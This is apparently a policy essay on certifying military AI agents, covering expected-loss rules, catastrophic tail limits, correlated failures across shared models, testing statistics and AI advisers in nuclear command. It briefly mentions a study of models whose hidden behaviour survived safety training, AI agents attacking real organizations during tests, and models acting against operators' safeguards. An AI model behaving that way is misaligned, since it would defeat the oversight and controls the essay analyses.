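The shortage of reviewers is arguably a choice, since Congress could pay for more of them and AI models could do part of the work. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the independent test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee's draft defense bill would also give that office the job of checking that autonomous weapons and military AI work against an enemy that adapts. An AI reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. Even if each review cost a tenth of the hypothetical five engineer-years, examining 100,000 agents would cost $15 billion.

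The claim that most errors are recoverable has a different weakness, which is that nobody has counted the errors. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's platform for managing data on civilian harm has lost its funding, and that a senior steering committee on civilian harm has stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional hearing in September that the military has little ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes. The Senate draft would help by creating a repository for failures and near misses.

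Until such data exist, the claim has to rest on what the agent is permitted to do. The battalion's parts agent can do little that a clerk can't cancel, however often it errs. This reasoning works better for an agent's actions than for its writing, because people may use its text in more serious decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists, suggests "firebreaks" against this drift. A tool introduced for support work would need a new review, new tests and new authorization before it took on a riskier function.

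No AI agent is known to have caused mass deaths or disabled a fleet of weapons, but that record is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. The United States certifies its nuclear warheads even though it has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and a single release of the NotPetya malware caused billions of dollars in damage.

Human approval of every strike, which skeptics may cite, is a safeguard only if the approver has the time, information and standing to refuse. At the September hearing, according to Military Times, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut some decisions in her country from hours to minutes. She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognize a bad recommendation and act in time.

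Deployments that just miss the line for the top tier could cause more total harm than the few above it, because there are so many of them. A small top tier is therefore defensible only if the deployments below it still get serious, cheaper reviews. The office also needs numbers to decide close cases.

### The expected-loss rule

The office should certify a deployment when the loss it can expect to avoid is greater than what certification costs, including the cost of waiting for it. In symbols, it should certify when

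T × L × (p₀ − p₁) > C + D

T is the number of years in service and L is the loss if the bad event happens. The yearly chance of that event is p₀ without certification and p₁ with it. C is the price of the certificate and D is the cost of the delay.

The figures below are illustrative and assume five years of service, a $20 million certificate and a process that cuts the risk tenfold.

| | Supply agent | Cyber agent | Cyber agent, lower estimate |
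|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the bad event | 1% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Loss if it happens | $1 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss over five years | $50,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Loss avoided by certifying | $45,000 | $90 million | $9 million |
| Worth $20 million, ignoring delay? | No | Yes | No |

Certifying the supply agent would cost more than 400 times what it would save, so the agent clearly doesn't warrant it. The cyber agent warrants certification unless the delay costs more than $70 million. To be exempt, the unit would have to show that relying on people or older tools during a nine-month wait would cost it nearly $8 million a month.

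At a tenth of the assumed probability, the cyber agent fails as well. The verdict changes at a yearly chance of about 0.044 percent, or one in 2,250, and nobody has measured whether any real agent is above or below that figure. The office can use the rule to see that this probability matters most, but not to estimate it.

The rule should also compare certification with cheaper measures, not just with doing nothing, and credit it only for reducing the risk those measures would leave. Suppose a $1 million gateway would cut the cyber agent's risk fivefold, lowering the expected loss from $100 million to $20 million. Full certification would lower it to $10 million but cost $19 million more than the gateway. Since the extra cost exceeds the further $10 million reduction in expected loss, the agent that met the rule in the table no longer does.

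Deaths are harder to handle, but the weapons safety standard puts one death in the same severity category as a $10 million loss, which gives a crude exchange rate. Suppose a strike-recommending agent has a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a wrong strike that kills ten civilians. The expected loss is $5 million a year, and a tenfold cut in risk would save $22.5 million over five years, just enough to pay for the certificate. Halving the risk would save only $12.5 million, which would not cover the cost. For an agent whose danger lies in bad advice, certification would probably come closer to halving the risk than to cutting it tenfold.

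The law of war doesn't value lives this way, and a commander's duty to avoid civilian deaths still applies when the result is negative. The calculation is useful only for choosing between kinds of review, and it can't justify having no review.

### Catastrophic tails

A single loss figure leaves out much worse events. Suppose the cyber agent could also cause a $1 trillion disaster, a hundred times worse than the $10 billion event and a hundred times less likely. That disaster adds $20 million a year to the expected loss, as much as the original event, and the saving from certification doubles to $180 million. An analyst could then add another event, again a hundred times worse and a hundred times less likely, and the total would depend on where the analyst stopped.

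The nuclear program avoids this difficulty by limiting the probability of named outcomes. A warhead designer has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit whether or not a cost calculation supports it. Chauncey Starr, a founder of modern risk analysis, proposed something similar for nuclear power, with an upper bound of one in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk of death and a design target of one in 100 million.

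The office could do the same for its top tier. It would use the expected-loss rule for most deployments, but it would set a maximum probability for outcomes such as the loss of many weapons at once, regardless of the estimated savings.

A ceiling on the chance that an agent causes a catastrophe leaves out the danger of going without the agent. A defensive agent might have a small chance of shutting down a command's network by mistake, while an enemy has a larger chance of shutting it down if the agent isn't there. The ceiling should therefore apply to the total chance of the outcome from any cause, assessed both with and without the agent. Agents that make a catastrophe less likely overall could then be allowed.

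### One model behind many agents

Most users of GenAI.mil can choose from three vendors' models, so a fault in one model could appear in thousands of agents on the same day. The rule as written treats each deployment separately and does not account for this risk.

Suppose 100 units each run a patching agent, and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, one agent fails about every ten years, and two fail in the same year about once in two centuries. If a shared flaw causes all the failures, all 100 agents fail together about once in 1,000 years, and none fail in other years.

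The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the average loss is higher when units fail simultaneously, because a unit that fails alone can borrow launchers from its neighbors. If a single failure costs $1 million, independent failures cost about $100,000 a year across the force. If a simultaneous failure costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, a hundred times as much.

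Running several agents on the same model also undermines safeguards. If two agents check the same patch, one flaw in their shared model can make both miss a problem. A warhead's two stronglinks use different patterns so that one flaw can't defeat both.

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Air Force cyber officer Maj. Cody Nichols (2026) argues that an agent's bad day, unlike a soldier's, can spread to a thousand others. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models with a hidden behavior that survived later safety training. He also sees an advantage in shared weights, because a unit that controls them and finds one flaw can look for it in every copy and retrain them all. That benefit is real, but it comes only after someone has found the flaw.

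The office should therefore add up the losses from all the agents that could fail together and set their tier by the total. This moves some modest deployments into a higher tier. It also makes certification more affordable, since one $20 million certificate might cover a gate that 100 units use. Running several different models would reduce the risk of simultaneous failure, but reviewers would have to test each one.

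### Who sets the numbers

The cyber agent belongs in the strictest tier if its yearly chance of a serious event is 0.2 percent, but not if it is 0.04 percent. A program manager who wants the agent in service could argue for the lower figure, and no evidence would contradict him. Showing that the rate is below 0.04 percent would take about 7,500 agent-years without a serious event.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that something like this has already happened across military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They say that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have used the idea of an arms race to lower the standard of proof, and kept safety engineering terms while changing their meaning.

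Khlaaf and Myers West give the safety case as one example. In older industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Someone other than its writer sets the acceptable level of risk beforehand. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies write safety cases without a prior threshold, or use the safety case to choose the threshold. They also object to general tests of capability. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against specific requirements, and a high score on puzzles is no evidence that a model can identify targets.

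They draw on Starr for the question of who decides. In his account of a democracy, technical experts estimate the risk, and elected officials, regulators and the public decide how much of it to accept. He associated autocracy with a system in which the social cost of accidents follows the expected value of direct harm, so that "the decision process is rather automatic". The same criticism applies to the expected-loss rule, because an office that followed the rule automatically would leave the decision to whoever wrote the estimates.

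The rule is still better than an unexplained judgment, because anyone can see which number a program changed. To protect it from manipulation, Congress or officials with no stake in deployment could set the ceilings, the loss figures and a default probability before any program applies. The default should be pessimistic, and a program would need evidence to use a lower probability. Reviewers can skew the numbers too, since nobody blames them for a tool that never entered service, so a program should be able to challenge the default before a third party.

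Khlaaf and Myers West treat the idea that a model might act against its operators' safety measures as speculation, but AI agents attacked real organizations during tests in 2026. Their argument about thresholds doesn't depend on that point. If anything, the attacks strengthen it, because the companies running the tests had misjudged the risks.

### Qualifying agents on real missions

Nichols thinks commanders should treat agents as subordinates rather than as equipment that an engineer approves, and should qualify them on real missions and take responsibility for the risk. He argues that general scores mislead, citing an Anthropic model that solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

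He proposes giving half a dozen officers an agent unit each for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations, then move to other work that doesn't involve physical force, and would "hold the line before kinetic force". They would keep records of model versions, orders and human interventions. If commanders retrained a model, their certifying officers would have to validate it again.

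This is closer to certification than it sounds. Missions test the agent, the staff and the network together, and participants in the Federation's meeting also wanted tests of the whole human-AI team. A unit that ran ten missions a day for a year without a serious failure would have good evidence that the failure rate was below about 0.08 percent. For most of the office's list, that is better evidence than a laboratory could provide, and much cheaper.

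Qualification on the job can't work where the first failure is a disaster, because it assumes that somebody survives to learn from mistakes. Nichols accepts this limit for foreign models, which he would use only "where one firing is survivable", but it makes sense for every model. His choice to start with cyber operations before the use of physical force is also doubtful, because an attack agent on an open network can do more damage than a small drone with a warhead.

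Nichols's own experience comes from a hobby in which agents in his basement buy underpriced computer hardware, and he says this doesn't translate to combat. Having a commander own a risk is useful because it gives the commander a strong reason to be careful and leaves someone to answer for the result, but it doesn't make the risk smaller.

### Warranting certification and being able to obtain it

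The expected-loss rule determines only whether the office should want surety-grade certification. A deployment can therefore warrant certification even when no evidence available today would justify issuing the certificate.

Showing by testing that a failure rate is below *p* at 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*p* clean trials. This is the 3/*n* limit solved for *n*, and it holds because (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row at failure rate *p*, must fall to 5 percent. Industrial safety engineers grade protective devices into four safety integrity levels by how often they fail when needed. The table converts some of the failure limits for these levels, which Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, into numbers of clean trials.

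| Highest acceptable failure rate | Where engineers use it | Clean, independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Safety integrity level 1 | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 | Level 2 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Level 3 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Level 4 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | Nuclear warhead in an accident | About 3 million |

The tenfold cut in the cyber example would only just qualify for level 1, so it asks little of certification by industrial standards.

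One failure among the three million trials would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. The median run in AISI's hardest hacking exercise cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, three million runs would cost about $500 million and take six months with 10,000 copies running at once. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost, because the vendor would probably have released a newer model by then.

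The harder requirement is that the trials be independent and resemble the real job. Running one scenario three million times shows only how an agent handles that scenario. At the September hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that statistical AI can give substantially different outputs after small changes in its inputs. A clean result in one situation is therefore weaker evidence about a similar situation than it would be for ordinary equipment. An enemy will also look for inputs the testers left out.

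The unit of measurement also matters, because even at one failure per million decisions, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would fail about every three years.

When certification is warranted and unobtainable, the office has three options, and it should try them in this order.

An agent can stay in service without permission to take the one action that put it in the top tier. A patching agent, for example, can write patches for a person to install. Withholding the permission takes little effort and is reliable, but it gives up the permission's benefits. If the agent's whole purpose is the dangerous action, withholding permission amounts to refusing to deploy it.

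Placing a simple gate between the agent and the effect, such as a gateway that filters the agent's commands, lets reviewers certify the gate instead of the agent. They can assume that the agent will always misbehave, so they don't need the probability that it will, which nobody has measured. The gate's failure rate must still be low enough for the number of times the agent tries a forbidden action. If an agent tries ten times a year and the gate fails once in 10,000 tries, the action gets through about once in 1,000 years. A gate also doesn't protect against bad advice from the agent.

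A senior official can accept the risk by signing for a named deployment, for a limited time, after reading what reviewers couldn't establish. The weapons safety rules already work this way for high risks. The signature doesn't make the agent safer, but requiring it stops a program manager from accepting a risk that could affect the whole force. This option should not be available for outcomes subject to a ceiling, because an official could then waive the ceiling.

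### AI that only advises within nuclear command and control

NC3 is the hardest test of these rules, because advice there could contribute to a nuclear war. US policy puts a person in charge. In 2025 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that a person would remain "in the loop" at every step that matters to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, including supplying the information for it. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes that statement and Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, which says AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision.

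The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would go further and ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. The draft isn't law. The House passed its own bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests the bill's contents were still unsettled in early December.

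An AI adviser can satisfy all of these rules and still be dangerous. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a hypothetical chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, judges whether an attack is under way and gives the national leader a confident recommendation. A human makes the decision, so the chain meets the "in the loop" requirement. But all of the leader's information comes through the AI, and people tend to defer to computers.

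Lin cites a false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live US warning computer. He argues that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a good training tape looks like one. Officers were able to identify the alarm as false because they bypassed that computer and checked directly with the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles.

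Existing nuclear safeguards would not stop a launch that a president ordered because of a false warning. Most US nuclear weapons have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorized code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow the process and leave time for human oversight. They prevent unauthorized use, but the president's order would be valid, so the locks would open. None of the four surety standards forbids a launch ordered by competent authority, so an advisory agent could pass a strict surety review and still help start a war by mistake. Certifiers would have to add another forbidden outcome, such as the President being told that a warning is confirmed when every confirmation came through the same AI.

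Suppose a nuclear war would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's economic output and surely too low. Under the expected-loss rule, with the same assumptions as before, a $20 million certificate is worth buying if the agent raises the yearly chance of nuclear war by more than about one in 22 million. Nobody could gather the evidence to show that an adviser adds less risk than that, since there has never been a real nuclear missile attack on the United States to test a warning system against.

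The three remaining options apply differently to different jobs. Lin lists six conditions that make an AI use in the nuclear enterprise less risky. He says a use makes more sense the more of them it meets, but he doesn't rank them or combine them into a score. The entries below apply his conditions to three uses and are open to dispute.

| Lin's condition | Forecasting which missile parts will wear out | Combining warning-sensor data | Proposing options in a crisis |
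|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Industry does something similar | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Sometimes |
| Reviewers can check it against a clear truth | Yes | Only with drills and past false alarms | No |
| Staff can carry on without it | Yes | If they still see the raw data | If they still write their own options |
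| A separate safeguard limits the worst result | Inspections | A second type of sensor | Only the leader's judgment |

Parts forecasting needs ordinary review. For warning data, the most important restriction the office could impose is that the AI not be the only route by which information reaches a decision-maker. If people can still see each sensor's own output and a second type of sensor has to agree, the AI is only one of several sources of evidence. The separate route is simple enough to certify even though the model isn't, but it would also have to keep working when operators are busy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing such tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because people who trust a tool too much can end up watching a decision instead of making it.

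Generating options in a crisis is the use that fits surety-grade certification worst, because no gate can separate wise options from foolish ones and testers have no clear truth to compare them against. Participants in the Federation's February meeting thought AI support for decision-making could present extreme risks, and one panelist said that slow human channels can calm a crisis. The office would do best not to authorize this use during a crisis but to allow it in peacetime planning, when staff have weeks to check the work.

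Even a strict rule for NC3 depends on knowing which systems count as NC3. Retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that many others feed into them or could. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, but according to the Federation's memo, simpler forms of AI are already used in early warning. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as AI.

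Shanahan worries more about tools outside the boundary. A language model that helps an analyst summarize a regional crisis could shape an assessment that later reaches nuclear planners, who may not know that AI was involved. He would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The office would then learn when an agent it had listed as an office assistant had begun to inform nuclear decisions, though disclosure wouldn't make the agent's summaries correct.
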